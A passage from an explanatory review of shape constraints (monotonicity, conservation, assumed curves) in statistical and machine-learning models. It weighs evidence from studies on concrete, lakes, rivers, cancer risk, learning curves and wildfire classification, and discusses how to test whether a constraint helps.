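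Scarpa and colleagues suggest that the history inputs already do much of what the penalty is meant to do. Each of these inputs can only rise as the module ages, so a network that follows them closely will rarely predict that a module is getting younger. The study didn't test the penalty on a network without these inputs, so we can't tell whether a constraint would have helped a network that made this error more often.

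One of the inputs estimates accumulated damage with a three-coefficient formula, which the researchers fitted to the lifetimes of all 24 modules, including the held-out ones. This could slightly exaggerate the benefit of the history, but not that of the penalty. The held-out modules also ran under the same four operating conditions as the training modules, so the study tests prediction for new modules but not for new conditions.

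### A penalty tied to a straight line

Most monotonicity penalties compare a model's slope with zero, but *DIM* (Salim, Yu and Zhao, 2025) compares it with a linear trend. For each batch of training examples, the method fits a straight line to the network's predictions as a function of one input. It then sorts the predictions from lowest to highest and penalizes any step from one prediction to the next that is smaller than the line implies.

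This penalty doesn't enforce a direction. Suppose a network's predictions fall from 3 to 2 to 1 as the input rises from 1 to 2 to 3. The fitted line also falls and matches the predictions exactly, so the penalty is zero. A curve that rises steeply and then levels off does get a penalty, because part of it rises more slowly than the line. The published formula therefore favours straight lines over rising curves.

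They tested the method on ride-hailing trips between 67,498 pairs of districts in Chicago and held out a random fifth of the pairs. They applied the penalty to one of five inputs at a time, in four types of network, and tried five penalty weights for each combination. With the best weight, the mean squared error fell in 19 of the 20 combinations, by up to 36 percent, but the mean absolute error rose in eight of them.

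These results don't show that the penalty improves prediction, even in-domain, because choosing the best of five weights produces apparent gains even if the penalty does nothing. If six training runs differ only by chance, the best of five will beat the sixth in five cases out of six. The 20 combinations also share only four unpenalized networks, so one that happens to perform badly can produce five apparent gains. For the two smallest weights and the four inputs that describe commuting and employment, the penalty reduced the squared error in 17 of 32 cases, about what chance would produce. For one combination, the error was 14.4 without the penalty, 12.3 with a weight of 0.2 and 21.0 with a weight of 0.4.

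### Engine emissions and magnetization curves

Engineers often want a constraint for regions where they have no measurements, and there it is easier to judge a curve by its appearance than by its error. Kronberger, Haider and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of Physical Knowledge in Empirical Models*, modeled three emission outputs of a diesel engine as functions of 11 settings, using about 1,500 measurements and cubic polynomials with about 50 terms. A manually tuned polynomial behaved implausibly in parts of the input space, so they fitted another whose output could never fall as one of the settings rose.

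The new curves extrapolated plausibly, and their training error was slightly higher. The higher error is not evidence of how well the curves predict, because adding a constraint to a least-squares fit with the same terms can never reduce its training error. Testing the extrapolation would require emissions measured outside the original range of settings. The slides list the lack of such a test among the limitations: "Improved extrapolation has not been quantified".

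Engineers know much more about the magnetization of iron and similar materials than whether it rises or falls with the field. A magnetization curve gives the magnetic flux density B, in teslas, that a field of strength H, in amperes per metre, produces in a material. Part of B comes from the field itself and equals 4π × 10⁻⁷ · H. The rest, the polarization J, comes from the material and levels off once the field is strong enough. Manufacturers often measure the curve only at weak fields, well before J levels off, so designers have to extend it.

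In *Improving the Flexibility of Shape-Constrained Symbolic Regression with Extended Constraints* (2022), Piringer, Wagner and colleagues used symbolic regression to find formulas for B, but also constrained J and the material's relative permeability, which depends on the slope of the curve. For example, J had to stay between 1.956 and 1.96 teslas at every field strength from 500,000 to 1,000,000 amperes per metre. At the upper end of that range, the field itself contributes 1.257 teslas, so B has to lie between 3.213 and 3.217 teslas, which leaves almost nothing for the data to determine there.

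They ran three kinds of genetic search 30 times each, with and without these extra constraints. With the constraints, the median test error fell from 0.025 to 0.018 for the first search, from 0.756 to 0.024 for the second and from 0.017 to 0.008 for the third, but the searches took between 1.7 and 2.4 times as long. The third search without the constraints was slightly more accurate than the first with them, so the choice of search again mattered about as much as the constraints.

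The slides don't describe the test points, so these errors may not measure extrapolation. According to the slides, engineers usually extend such curves by hand with a standard formula. If some of the test points came from such an extension, the errors partly measure agreement with that formula. The size of the errors suggests that most of them arise elsewhere on the curve. If they are in squared teslas, an error of 0.008 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.09 teslas, more than 20 times the width of the range that the constraints allow at strong fields. Either the fitted formulas violated the constraints or they were inaccurate mainly at weaker fields.

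### Concrete older than any in the training data

Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, ran the clearest out-of-domain test of a constrained network. They trained networks to predict the strength of concrete from its age and the amounts of seven ingredients, using only samples up to 15 days old, and tested them on 706 older samples, which were up to a year old. Concrete gets stronger as it ages, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its age.

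Their constraint applies to the average effect of age. To find the average at 28 days, the method takes every mixture in the training data, sets its age to 28 days, and averages the network's predictions. A penalty then pulls these averages towards the curve

a · ln(age) + b

The method learns a and b during training, so the engineer supplies only the form of the curve. This soft constraint restricts only the average, so the network can still predict that one mixture hardens faster than another.

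The researchers tested two versions of the penalty. One checked the average only at ages in the training data, and the other at evenly spaced ages across the whole range. They trained models with each version on 100, 50 and 25 samples, using 20 random splits of the data for each size.

At all three training sizes, networks with the penalty applied over the whole age range had far lower error on older concrete than networks without a constraint. Their error was close to that of networks trained on samples of every age. When the penalty applied only at the training ages, the error was somewhat lower than without a constraint at the largest training size, but no better or even worse at the smaller sizes. Both versions assume the same curve, so the difference comes from where the penalty applies. The researchers chose the penalty weights using only young concrete.

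Monotonicity alone would probably not have produced this gain. If strength follows the logarithmic curve, a network could match it up to day 15 and then continue in a straight line at the same slope. Between day 15 and day 365, the line would rise more than seven times as far as the curve. It would still satisfy both monotonicity and concavity constraints, because it always rises and never bends upwards.

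Claes and colleagues also tested APHYNITY, which adds the logarithmic curve to an unconstrained network and tries to keep the network's share small. On the older concrete, it did about as badly as the unconstrained networks alone. Nothing in this design restricts the network's output beyond day 15, and its errors are added to the logarithmic curve.

They found the same pattern for the acidity of rivers and lakes. They assumed that pH rises with the logarithm of alkalinity, trained on sites with alkalinity below 250 microequivalents per litre, and tested on sites above that, where typical values reach 8,000. Applying the penalty over the whole range again greatly reduced the error, while applying it at the training values gave the worst models. But the data set contains estimates for river basins, not direct measurements. If the people who made them used a logarithmic relationship, the test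 favours a network that assumes one.

In a simulation of a damped pendulum, networks were trained on swings that began within 135 degrees of the resting position and tested on swings that began farther out. A penalty improved the forecasts when it was applied over all angles, but not when it was applied only at the training angles.

### Conserving water in models of rivers

A conservation constraint requires the water that enters a river basin to equal the water that leaves plus any change in what the basin stores. It neither implies monotonicity nor follows from it. A model in which more rain always means more flow could turn 100 millimetres of rain into 150 millimetres of river water, while a model that conserves water could, for a while, release less after a wetter week by keeping more in storage.

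*MC-LSTM* (2021) introduced an LSTM that conserves mass by design. *Fast-Slow Streamflow Model Using Mass-Conserving LSTM* (Martins, 2021) describes the network's memory cells as stores of water. Rain enters the cells. Other inputs control how the water moves between them and into the river, but can't create or destroy it. Martins adapted this design to separate fast from slow flow and applied it to 32 river gauges in southern Brazil.

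Studies disagree on whether an ordinary LSTM needs such a constraint. *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the total river flow an unconstrained LSTM predicted for each basin over nine years matched the runoff from the land about as well as the measured flow and a physical model's predictions did. But *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (2021) reports that an LSTM did not conserve water when the researchers altered its inputs. The LSTM predicted snowmelt flow badly even when the snowfall they supplied was within the observed range.

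Both results can be right. A network fitted to measured flows will get the long-term total roughly right under ordinary conditions, because the measurements nearly balance. But it may not have learned how a change in snowfall affects the flow months later. Altering the inputs tests that relationship and also creates combinations of weather that may never have occurred in the training data.

Neither study compares a conserving network with an ordinary one on floods larger than any in the training data, so they can't show whether the constraint improves extrapolation. It could help, because conservation stops a network from predicting a flood with more water than the basin received and had in storage. It could also hurt. If the rain gauges catch 10 percent too little, a network that must conserve the measured rain can't produce the full flow, while an ordinary network can learn to correct for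 the shortfall.

*Physics Guided Recurrent Neural Networks For Modeling Dynamical Systems* (2018) combines the density constraint with energy conservation, which requires a lake's average temperature to change in step with the heat it gains and loses. With this addition, the predicted depth of the thermocline, the layer where temperature changes fastest with depth, moved more smoothly from day to day. The smoother predictions are more plausible but not necessarily more accurate.

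### When the error fell

Constraints helped most when they covered the region where the model was tested. The concrete study is the most direct evidence, because it changed only the location of the penalty points. In the lake study where the penalty worked, it also covered the test dates.

For distant extrapolation, the constraint also had to limit how much the output changes, as a logarithmic curve or a known saturation level does. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) illustrates that models constrained to the same direction can still extrapolate differently. All the models it compares scored financial risk from simulated histories, with scores that never fell as exposure rose. Beyond the training data, the scores from tree ensembles became flat, as tree predictions do, while a strictly increasing model continued to rank the risks. Ranking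 is easier than predicting a value, because any strictly increasing function of a single input gives the correct order.

Constraints helped little when the model already got the same information from another source. For the power modules, most of the improvement came from the history inputs. In one simulated problem, Claes and colleagues constrained two inputs with simple linear effects. This barely changed the error, because unconstrained networks had learned those effects from as few as 50 samples. For concrete of all ages, the constrained networks were more accurate with few training samples, but the unconstrained ones matched them with 100. On Lake Mendota, averaging 100 predictions had already removed the errors that the hard constraint corrected in single predictions.

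A constraint often helps more when data are scarce, but only up to a point. The hard constraint helped more at Falling Creek, which had 7,588 measurements, than on Lake Mendota, which had 35,213. At Falling Creek, its advantage also grew as the researchers removed training data. On Mille Lacs, however, the penalty on density helped most clearly with 1,250 and 1,500 measurements, and almost not at all with 800. Karpatne and colleagues suggest that 800 measurements contained too little information for the penalty to improve on.

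Another simulated problem from Claes and colleagues had a similar result. The constrained effect was a parabola, and the method had to learn its coefficients. With 50 samples from the lower three quarters of the input's range, it estimated them too poorly to extend the curve accurately into the upper quarter, so the correct form helps only if the data can determine its unknown parameters.

The model class also has to be flexible enough. *Conformalized Rate-Adaptive Sensing* (2026) studies polynomials fitted to the early part of a sequence and extended to the rest. Forcing the fit to be monotone tightens a bound on the extrapolation error if the polynomial's degree is high enough to represent the true trend. If the degree is too low, the fit has a bias that the constraint may not correct. A tighter bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, as the constrained quadratic showed earlier.

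## When the assumed shape is wrong

The conditions printed for the Kotanchek problem may be false only because of a misprint, but a constraint that specialists chose carefully can also be wrong. The true relation may change direction outside the measured range. A constraint may correctly describe a cause's effect but contradict the averages in the data. Or specialists may assume a shape out of habit when few people have checked it.

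### Relations that turn outside the data

Water is densest at about 4 °C, so a constraint that its density never rises with temperature between 0 and 25 °C is false below that point. Density rises from 999.84 kilograms per cubic metre at 0 °C to a maximum of 999.97. An engineer who had measured only 999.70 at 10 °C, 998.21 at 20 °C and 997.05 at 25 °C might still impose the constraint, because most substances become less dense as they warm and the measurements fit that pattern.

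The error in density is tiny, but it changes which water sinks. Under the constraint, no water can be denser than water at 0 °C, so a lake model built on it would put the coldest water at the bottom in winter. Penn State's *Thermal Expansion and Density* explains that in large lakes that freeze over, the deep water is at 4 °C. The lake studies described earlier avoided this mistake because they constrained how density changes with depth, not with temperature.

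The three measurements contain a hint of the turn. A parabola through them peaks at about 1.5 °C, and the constraint would remove that peak. But the hint depends on very precise data. Raising the value at 20 °C by 0.1 would move the peak to near 6 °C, and lowering it by 0.1 would move the peak below −7 °C.

There is no such hint in the drag on a sphere. Engineers describe it with a drag coefficient, the drag force divided by ½ρAv², where ρ is the density of the fluid, A is the sphere's frontal area and v is its speed. According to Penn State, the coefficient of a smooth sphere is nearly constant over a wide range of speeds, then suddenly drops from between 0.4 and 0.5 to just below 0.1 as the speed doubles. For a ball 10 centimetres across in air, this happens between about 30 and 60 metres per second.

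The drag force on the ball is lower at 60 metres per second than at 30. Doubling the speed would quadruple the force if the drag coefficient stayed constant, but the coefficient falls by a factor of more than four. An engineer who has tested the ball only up to 30 metres per second might reasonably require that the force never fall as the speed rises, and that constraint would be wrong here.

The cause is a change in the thin layer of air next to the ball. At lower speeds, this layer flows smoothly and separates from the surface just before the ball's widest point, which leaves a wide wake and causes large drag. At higher speeds, the layer becomes turbulent and follows the surface for longer, so the wake is narrower. Every test below 30 metres per second measures the smooth flow, so more of these tests cannot show what the turbulent flow will do. An engineer relies most on a constraint where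 there are no measurements to show whether it is wrong.

Most of the error in this example comes from keeping the coefficient constant, which overestimates the force at 60 metres per second by a factor of more than four, with or without the constraint. The constraint matters more later, if the engineer obtains measurements from the drop and the constraint prevents the model from fitting them.

### When a helpful dose goes with worse outcomes

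Suppose raising the dose of a drug from 1 to 2 increases the chance of recovery from 80 to 85 percent in mild cases and from 40 to 50 percent in severe ones. Doctors treat 100 mild and 100 severe cases, and mostly give the higher dose to the severe ones. The table shows the expected recoveries.

| Patients | Dose 1 | Dose 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8.5 of 10 (85%) |
| Severe | 4 of 10 (40%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
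| All | 76 of 100 (76%) | 53.5 of 100 (53.5%) |

Dose 2 is better for both kinds of patient, but the average recovery rate falls from 76 to 53.5 percent as the dose rises, because 90 of the 100 patients on dose 2 are severe cases. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Suppose an analyst has no record of severity and fits a model in which recovery never falls as the dose rises. The least-squares fit pools the two averages, as isotonic regression does, and predicts 64.75 percent at both doses, the same as it would with no information about the dose.

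Whether the constraint is a mistake depends on the model's purpose. A hospital may want to forecast how many patients on each dose will recover if its doctors keep prescribing as before. Here the falling averages are correct, because a patient on dose 2 is probably a severe case. The constraint discards this information, which makes the forecasts wrong by about 11 percentage points at each dose.

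A doctor choosing a dose needs to know how the same patients would do on each one. If all 200 patients took dose 1, 60 percent would recover, and if they all took dose 2, 67.5 percent would. The unconstrained model wrongly predicts a higher recovery rate on dose 1. The constrained model predicts the same rate on both, which is less misleading but doesn't help the doctor choose.

The constraint also helps if the hospital starts assigning doses at random. Both doses are still within the measured range, but the dose no longer depends on severity. The unconstrained predictions are 16 points too high for dose 1 and 14 points too low for dose 2, while the constrained ones are off by less than 5 points. So the same constraint can make predictions worse under one prescribing policy and better under another.

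Recording severity and using it as an input would let a model fit all four recovery rates exactly. The model would then satisfy the constraint even without imposing it.

### Cancer models that contradicted doctors

Something similar seems to have happened with real patients. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) predicted whether bladder cancer would return in 435 patients from a British trial. Doctors expect the risk to rise with tumour stage, but in this trial the cancer returned in 45 percent of patients at the lowest stage and only 28 percent at the next. Abbas and colleagues suspect that patients with more advanced disease received more intensive treatment. They couldn't confirm this because the trial had no measure of treatment intensity that was independent enough of severity.

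They fitted boosted trees and then tested the direction of each effect. For each patient, they made one input one step worse, kept the others fixed, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. Raising the tumour stage lowered the predicted risk in 74 percent of cases. Not all of the model's reversals came from the averages in the data. Recurrence rose with the number of tumours, but adding tumours still lowered the predicted risk in 20 percent of cases.

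Monotonicity constraints on seven inputs eliminated these reversals without reducing accuracy. Accuracy, measured by AUC, was 0.723 with the constraints and 0.718 without them, a difference well within what chance could produce. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient whose cancer returned than to one whose cancer did not, so guessing scores 0.5.

In the constrained model, however, tumour stage fell to 17th in importance among the 18 inputs, and other inputs supplied nearly the same information. As with the dose, the constraint mainly removed the input rather than making the model use it in the expected direction. Abbas and colleagues defend this result by arguing that a reversal caused by treatment habits won't carry over to a clinic with different habits. That is plausible, but their test doesn't show it. When they left some hospitals out of the training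 data and tested the models on those hospitals, both had an AUC of 0.721. All the hospitals belonged to the same trial, so their treatment habits may have been too similar for a difference to appear.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, from 85,432 American men with prostate cancer, to predict whether each man would survive for ten years after surgery or radiation therapy. The team identified nine inputs for which survival should never improve as the value rises, by surveying five clinicians and then consulting one of its own doctors. The nine inputs included age, several measures of cancer stage and the level of PSA, a protein measured in the blood. Even when trained on 68,345 patients, an unconstrained model predicted survival that went up and down as stage or PSA rose.

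The constraints removed these reversals and left the AUC at 0.77. Vallon and colleagues then repeated the comparison with training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, using 300 random samples of each size. The constrained models were more accurate than the unconstrained ones when trained on 100 or 200 patients, and about as accurate when trained on 300 or more.

Vallon and colleagues tested whether equal accuracy meant that the data couldn't distinguish true constraints from false ones. They reversed the constraints, so that survival could never get worse with age, stage or any of the other constrained inputs. The reversed models were significantly less accurate at every training size. So the data do contain evidence about direction, and a badly wrong set of constraints would have noticeably reduced accuracy. But the test reversed all nine constraints at once. A single false constraint among eight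 true ones could reduce accuracy very little, as the one on tumour stage did in the bladder cancer model.

They also asked six clinicians to compare a constrained and an unconstrained model on 216 patients, using charts of the inputs that most influenced each prediction. The clinicians preferred the constrained model 47.7 percent of the time, close to chance. They were more likely to choose it when the two models' charts differed more. Clinicians' reactions to individual predictions are therefore a weak check on whether a model follows clinical experience, at least with charts of this kind.

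### Learning curves that rise

A learning curve plots a machine-learning model's error against the amount of training data. People use these curves to estimate how much data they need, and usually assume that the error keeps falling, but more and more slowly. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) reports that many practitioners dismiss exceptions as products of artificial examples.

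For some models, the assumption has been proved. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) shows that when a normal distribution is fitted by maximum likelihood to data that really are normal, each additional measurement reduces the expected error, by less each time. All of the paper's proofs came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. But the result requires a model class that contains the true distribution, and earlier work had constructed cases in which more data make a wrongly specified model worse.

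Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, looked for exceptions to the expected learning-curve shape in ordinary use. Their database covers 28 learning methods and 265 data sets, with training sets that start at 16 examples and grow in small steps. They trained each method 25 times at each size and counted a curve as non-monotone only if the error at some larger size was significantly higher than at a smaller one, after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. On the 72 most carefully selected data sets, 11.1 percent of the curves were non-monotone. The share rises to 14.3 percent when it includes curves that broke only the expectation that gains shrink as the training set grows.

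How often the curves are non-monotone depends heavily on the method. None of the curves for boosted trees were, compared with 43 percent for linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that separates classes with straight boundaries. That method's error often peaks when the number of training examples is close to the number of inputs. Some of the peaks for neural networks came instead from the way the software split examples into batches. At certain training sizes, the last batch contained only one or a few examples, which disrupted the fit.

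Non-monotone curves are difficult to describe with the usual formulas. Yan and colleagues fitted the power law

error at n examples = a − b(n + d)^(−c)

which can only rise or only fall. The typical squared error of the fit was more than ten times larger for non-monotone curves than for monotone ones. That figure comes from the points used in the fit, so it doesn't measure extrapolation error. But the difficulty beyond the data is easy to see. Suppose a problem has 200 inputs and someone measures the error of linear discriminant analysis with up to 100 examples. The early part of the curve may fall smoothly, and the formula will then predict a lower error at 200 examples, just where the peak is likely to be.

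The database can also support the assumption, since about 86 percent of the curves passed the test. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) assumes that curves improve steadily with diminishing gains, but acknowledges that real curves in the database largely don't satisfy this. Both can be true, because violations of the exact assumption may be too small for a strict test to distinguish from noise.

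Another option is to make the assumption true. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) proposes using a statistical test to decide whether each newly trained model should replace the previous one. The resulting learning curve is monotone with high probability. This works for learning curves because people can choose which model to keep. It doesn't work for physical properties such as the density of water, which people can't choose.

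### Does a false constraint fail visibly?

A defender of constraints can reply that every extrapolation rests on some assumption, and that a constraint is at least explicit, so others can question it. If the constraint is false, the constrained model should fit the data poorly, and the engineer can then revise the constraint.

Friction tests provide some support for this reply. In *Comparing Shape-Constrained Regression Algorithms for Data Validation*, Bachinger and Kronberger (2022) fitted constrained models to 53 sets of measurements from a manufacturer of clutches and brakes. Specialists had judged 18 sets valid and 35 invalid because of problems such as badly calibrated sensors or loose friction pads. Bachinger and Kronberger flagged a set as invalid if a model's error was too high in any segment of the test. Constrained polynomials and constrained symbolic regression identified the invalid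 sets much better than unconstrained polynomials did, so a conflict between data and constraints raises the error. But a high error doesn't show whether the data or the constraints are wrong. Bachinger and Kronberger trusted the constraints and rejected the data. An engineer who did the same with drag measurements might discard the first evidence of the sudden drop.

A constraint that conflicts with the data can also leave the error almost unchanged. In the bladder cancer model, other inputs replaced the information in tumour stage. Kriuk (2026) proves in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* that a shape constraint can't raise the best model's error by more than removing the constrained inputs would. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect a wrong constraint when inputs carry overlapping information.

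Residuals, the differences between measurements and predictions, are more informative if the engineer plots them against the constrained input. In the dose example, the pooled model's residuals average +11.25 points at dose 1 and −11.25 at dose 2. If the constraint had only smoothed out noise, both averages would be close to zero. A monotonicity constraint that conflicts with the data usually produces a flat stretch in the fitted curve, so flat stretches are the place to check.

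Sen (2025), in *Kernel-Based Nonparametric Tests For Shape Constraints*, warns that imposing a shape during fitting can hide real violations. Sen therefore fits an unconstrained curve first, then tests whether its estimated slopes are farther from the allowed shape than their uncertainty would explain. A simpler test is enough for the two doses. With 100 patients on each dose, the fall of 22.5 points is more than three times its standard error. If the true averages were equal, chance would produce such a fall less than once in 1,000 trials. The test correctly rejects the claim that average recovery never falls as the dose rises. But it doesn't test whether the higher dose helps a given patient, so an analyst could still draw the wrong medical conclusion.

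Passing a test of monotonicity may be weak evidence that a curve is monotone. Some tests compare the averages of neighbouring groups of measurements, so they can miss a narrow or shallow dip. In simulations with 50 measurements in *Testing monotonicity via local least concave majorants* (2014), the test detected the larger violations in one group of curves at least 95 percent of the time, but the smaller ones at most 1 percent of the time. Detection can be rarer than the usual false-alarm rate of 5 percent because that rate applies to a completely flat curve, and a curve that rises almost everywhere triggers fewer alarms even if it has a dip. The choice of test also matters. In simulations with 200 measurements in *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* (2012), one test was much more likely than three others to detect a small dip.

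None of these checks can detect a turn beyond the data. To detect one, the engineer needs at least a few measurements there, chosen with some idea of what might go wrong. One run at 60 metres per second would reveal the drop in the sphere's drag coefficient, because the change is far larger than ordinary measurement error. A run at a much higher speed might not reveal the fall in drag, because drag eventually rises back to its earlier level and beyond, as NASA's *drag of a sphere* explains. The density of water differs by only 0.013 percent between 0 and 4 °C, so a cheap instrument would miss the turn even if the engineer measured at both temperatures.

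## How to measure whether a constraint helped

If an engineer fits a friction model with and without a constraint and finds nearly the same error on held-out data, the constraint may still be false or do harm. In the bladder cancer study, accuracy barely changed even though the constraint largely removed tumour stage from the model. Kriuk proves a bound that explains how this can happen and suggests what else the engineer should measure.

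### The bound and its proof

A function that ignores temperature stays constant as temperature changes, so it never rises and never falls. It therefore satisfies a monotonicity constraint in either direction. This means that the functions that ignore temperature are a subset of those that satisfy the constraint, which are in turn a subset of the whole model class. The best member of a larger set is at least as good as the best member of a smaller one, so

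lowest error in the class ≤ lowest error under the constraint ≤ lowest error without the input

Subtracting the first quantity from all three gives

0 ≤ cost of the constraint ≤ ablation gap

where the ablation gap is how much worse the best model becomes when we remove the constrained inputs.

The proof works for any measure of error. It also covers convexity, a single peak and a maximum slope, because a constant function satisfies all of them. It doesn't cover a positive minimum slope, which a constant function violates.

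A false constraint can remove all the accuracy that an input adds, as in the drug example, where the constrained model predicted no better than one without the dose. Losing nearly all of that accuracy is therefore evidence against the constraint, at least as a description of the data. If the input adds a lot of accuracy and the constraint removes little of it, this suggests that the data are compatible with the constraint. But if the input adds almost no accuracy, even a false constraint can remove almost none. The other inputs then carry the same information, and the comparison can't show whether the constraint is true.

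### Best possible models and fitted ones

The bound compares the best function in each set, judged by the error we want to measure. A fitting method instead finds the function with the lowest error on a limited number of noisy measurements, which is usually a different function.

With finite data, a true constraint can make a model more accurate by correcting errors caused by noise. The theorem doesn't predict the size of this benefit, because it compares models that have no noise to remove.

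Both sides of the bound can fail when models are fitted in one region and tested in another. Suppose a quantity rises from 1 to 2 between x = 0 and x = 1, then falls to 1.5 at x = 2. A straight line fitted to the first interval predicts 3 at x = 2, with or without a constraint that it must rise. A model that ignores x predicts the average, 1.5, which is correct. The ablation gap is −1.5, and the error added by the constraint is zero, which is above the gap. The bound would hold for the error at x = 2 if the engineer could choose each model to minimize that error, but this would require the missing measurement at x = 2.

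### The wildfire experiment

Kriuk tested the bound on 26,681 fire records from Eurasia. The models, all boosted trees with the same settings, classified each fire as a controlled burn, an uncontrolled burn or a wildfire, in increasing order of severity. They used four weather inputs (temperature, humidity, wind and precipitation) and, in some versions, latitude and longitude. The constraints applied only to the weather inputs, and fixed whether raising each one could increase or decrease the predicted severity.

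The score is macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average F1 score across all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. About 89 percent of the records are wildfires. A model that always predicts a wildfire has an F1 of 0.940 for that class and zero for the other two, so its macro-F1 is only 0.313.

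The table gives results for a random split and for a split that holds out whole blocks of land two degrees wide. For these constraints, Kriuk estimated the directions from the training data. Constraints with textbook directions reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

| Split | Coordinates | Unconstrained | Constrained | Without weather | Cost | Ablation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 0.8316 | 0.7843 | 0.7028 | 0.0473 | 0.1288 |
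| Random | No | 0.7358 | 0.3888 | 0.3132 | 0.3470 | 0.4226 |
| Blocks | Yes | 0.6029 | 0.5850 | 0.5602 | 0.0179 | 0.0427 |
| Blocks | No | 0.5030 | 0.3713 | 0.3132 | 0.1317 | 0.1898 |

On the random split, the same kind of constraint worsened performance by 0.0473 with coordinates and by 0.3470 without them. A model given a fire's location can learn which type is common there, so it depends less on the weather. Without coordinates, the constraint removes 82 percent of the weather's contribution, a harm that is easy to underestimate from the result with coordinates alone.

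According to the abstract, the gap fell from 0.1288 to 0.0427 because of the coordinates. But both figures come from models with coordinates, and only the split differs.

The unconstrained weather model's score fell by 0.23 when Kriuk changed from the random split to blocks, while the constrained model's fell by less than 0.02. This is possibly because an exact combination of weather values partly identifies a place and a day. Trees can then match fires to similar training records nearby, which is much harder for a monotone model. So the constraint may lower the score on the random split partly by removing a shortcut that wouldn't work in a new area. This can't be the whole explanation, because the constraint also lowered the score with blocks.

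Wider blocks made the gap smaller still. All the models in the next table have coordinates.

| Width of blocks | Unconstrained | Without weather | Ablation gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.6534 | 0.5592 | 0.0942 | 0.0456 |
| 2° | 0.6029 | 0.5602 | 0.0427 | 0.0179 |
| 5° | 0.5854 | 0.5670 | 0.0184 | 0.0229 |
| 10° | 0.5218 | 0.5168 | 0.0050 | −0.0139 |

When the data were split into 10-degree blocks, removing the weather variables barely changed the score, so no constraint on those variables could appear to worsen it much. Two studies could therefore report very different losses in performance from the same constraint because they split their data differently.

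Kriuk argues that constraints may still be worth imposing for extrapolation, but this experiment doesn't test that. Even with 10-degree blocks, each round held out about eight of the 40, so most held-out blocks probably had training data on several sides. Their weather may also have been well within the range of the training records.

### How large a difference must be

In the last two rows of the table, the cost falls outside the bound. It exceeds the gap with 5-degree blocks and is negative with 10-degree blocks. For 318 pairs of models, the theory determines which model's best possible version must score at least as well as the other's. The fitted models were in the wrong order in 18 of these pairs. Kriuk uses such reversals to estimate how precisely the experiment can measure a cost.

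The largest reversal, 0.0220, occurred when Kriuk added sunshine as an input and required the predicted severity not to rise with it. A model with this constraint could have matched the model without sunshine by ignoring that input, but the fitted one scored lower. Kriuk therefore treats any drop in score from a constraint as impossible to interpret if it is below 0.0220, including the 0.0179 drop for 2-degree blocks. When the ablation gap is below 0.0220, as it is for 5-degree and 10-degree blocks, there is no point in fitting the constrained model to measure the drop. An engineer can calculate the gap with only two fits, one with the weather inputs and one without.

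The threshold is a useful but rough warning. Kriuk used a single random seed and calls 0.0220 a lower limit, since other seeds could produce larger reversals. The rule also counts a real benefit from reducing noise as measurement error, because both can put models in the wrong order. An engineer testing whether a constraint helps with limited data is looking for that benefit. Repeating the comparison with new samples and seeds would distinguish a small but consistent gain from an accidental one.

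### Obeying the constraint and predicting well

Kriuk also measured how often the unconstrained model broke the textbook constraints. The test moved each weather input slightly down and up and checked whether the prediction changed in the right direction, ignoring very small changes. The model with coordinates broke the constraints about 48 percent of the time on both the random split and the 2-degree blocks, which is close to chance. Enforcing the constraints worsened the score by 0.0501 on the random split and 0.0143 on the blocks. One could report the violation rate as a failure to learn the physics, and the change in score as proof that enforcing the physics doesn't hurt performance.

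The two measures can be independent because a violation may have almost no effect on the prediction. Suppose friction depends only on pressure, and a model predicts it perfectly except for an extra term of 0.000001 · T. At every point, the model breaks the rule that friction must not rise with temperature, so its violation rate is 100 percent. Yet between 50 and 150 °C the extra term changes by only 0.0001, a hundredth of the noise in one test. Conversely, a model that always predicts the same friction has a violation rate of zero but may predict very badly.

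The size of a violation is worth reporting along with its frequency. *HydroTuring* (2026) reports a test of a publicly released LSTM for forecasting floods, in which adding 120 millimetres of rain to the input lowered the predicted runoff by 0.18 millimetres per day. The model predicted more runoff for a wetter river basin and kept runoff within the limits set by rainfall, but it failed every test that moved its inputs outside the conditions it was trained on. Engineers should therefore measure violations separately inside and outside the training domain. They still need to compare predictions with real outcomes.

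### Choosing what to hold out

To test extrapolation, the engineer needs to hold out measurements that are about as far from the remaining data, relative to its range, as the plates of interest are from the full data. In the clutch example, the tests cover 50 to 150 °C and the engineer wants a prediction at 220 °C. That plate is at 2.4 on the rescaled axis used earlier, where the training domain runs from −1 to 1. If the engineer fits the model only to tests between 50 and 109 °C and rescales the axis to match, 150 °C is also at about 2.4. The tests between 109 and 150 °C can show how the error grows over a comparable relative distance, but they can't reveal a change in the material that begins at 180 °C.

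The same principle appears in work on maps. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, simulated forest biomass in the Amazon basin so that they knew the true error everywhere. They fitted random forests to samples with different layouts and compared three ways to estimate that error:

- Random splits worked when the samples were spread randomly over the map, but underestimated the error when the samples were clustered.
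- Splits by geographic block overestimated the error unless the samples were strongly clustered.
- Splits that matched the distances between the samples and the places to be predicted were reliable for all the layouts within the sampled area.

All three underestimated the error when the model predicted a new region. Linnenbrink and colleagues explain that parts of a new region may differ from anything in the data, and no split of the existing samples can reproduce that difference.

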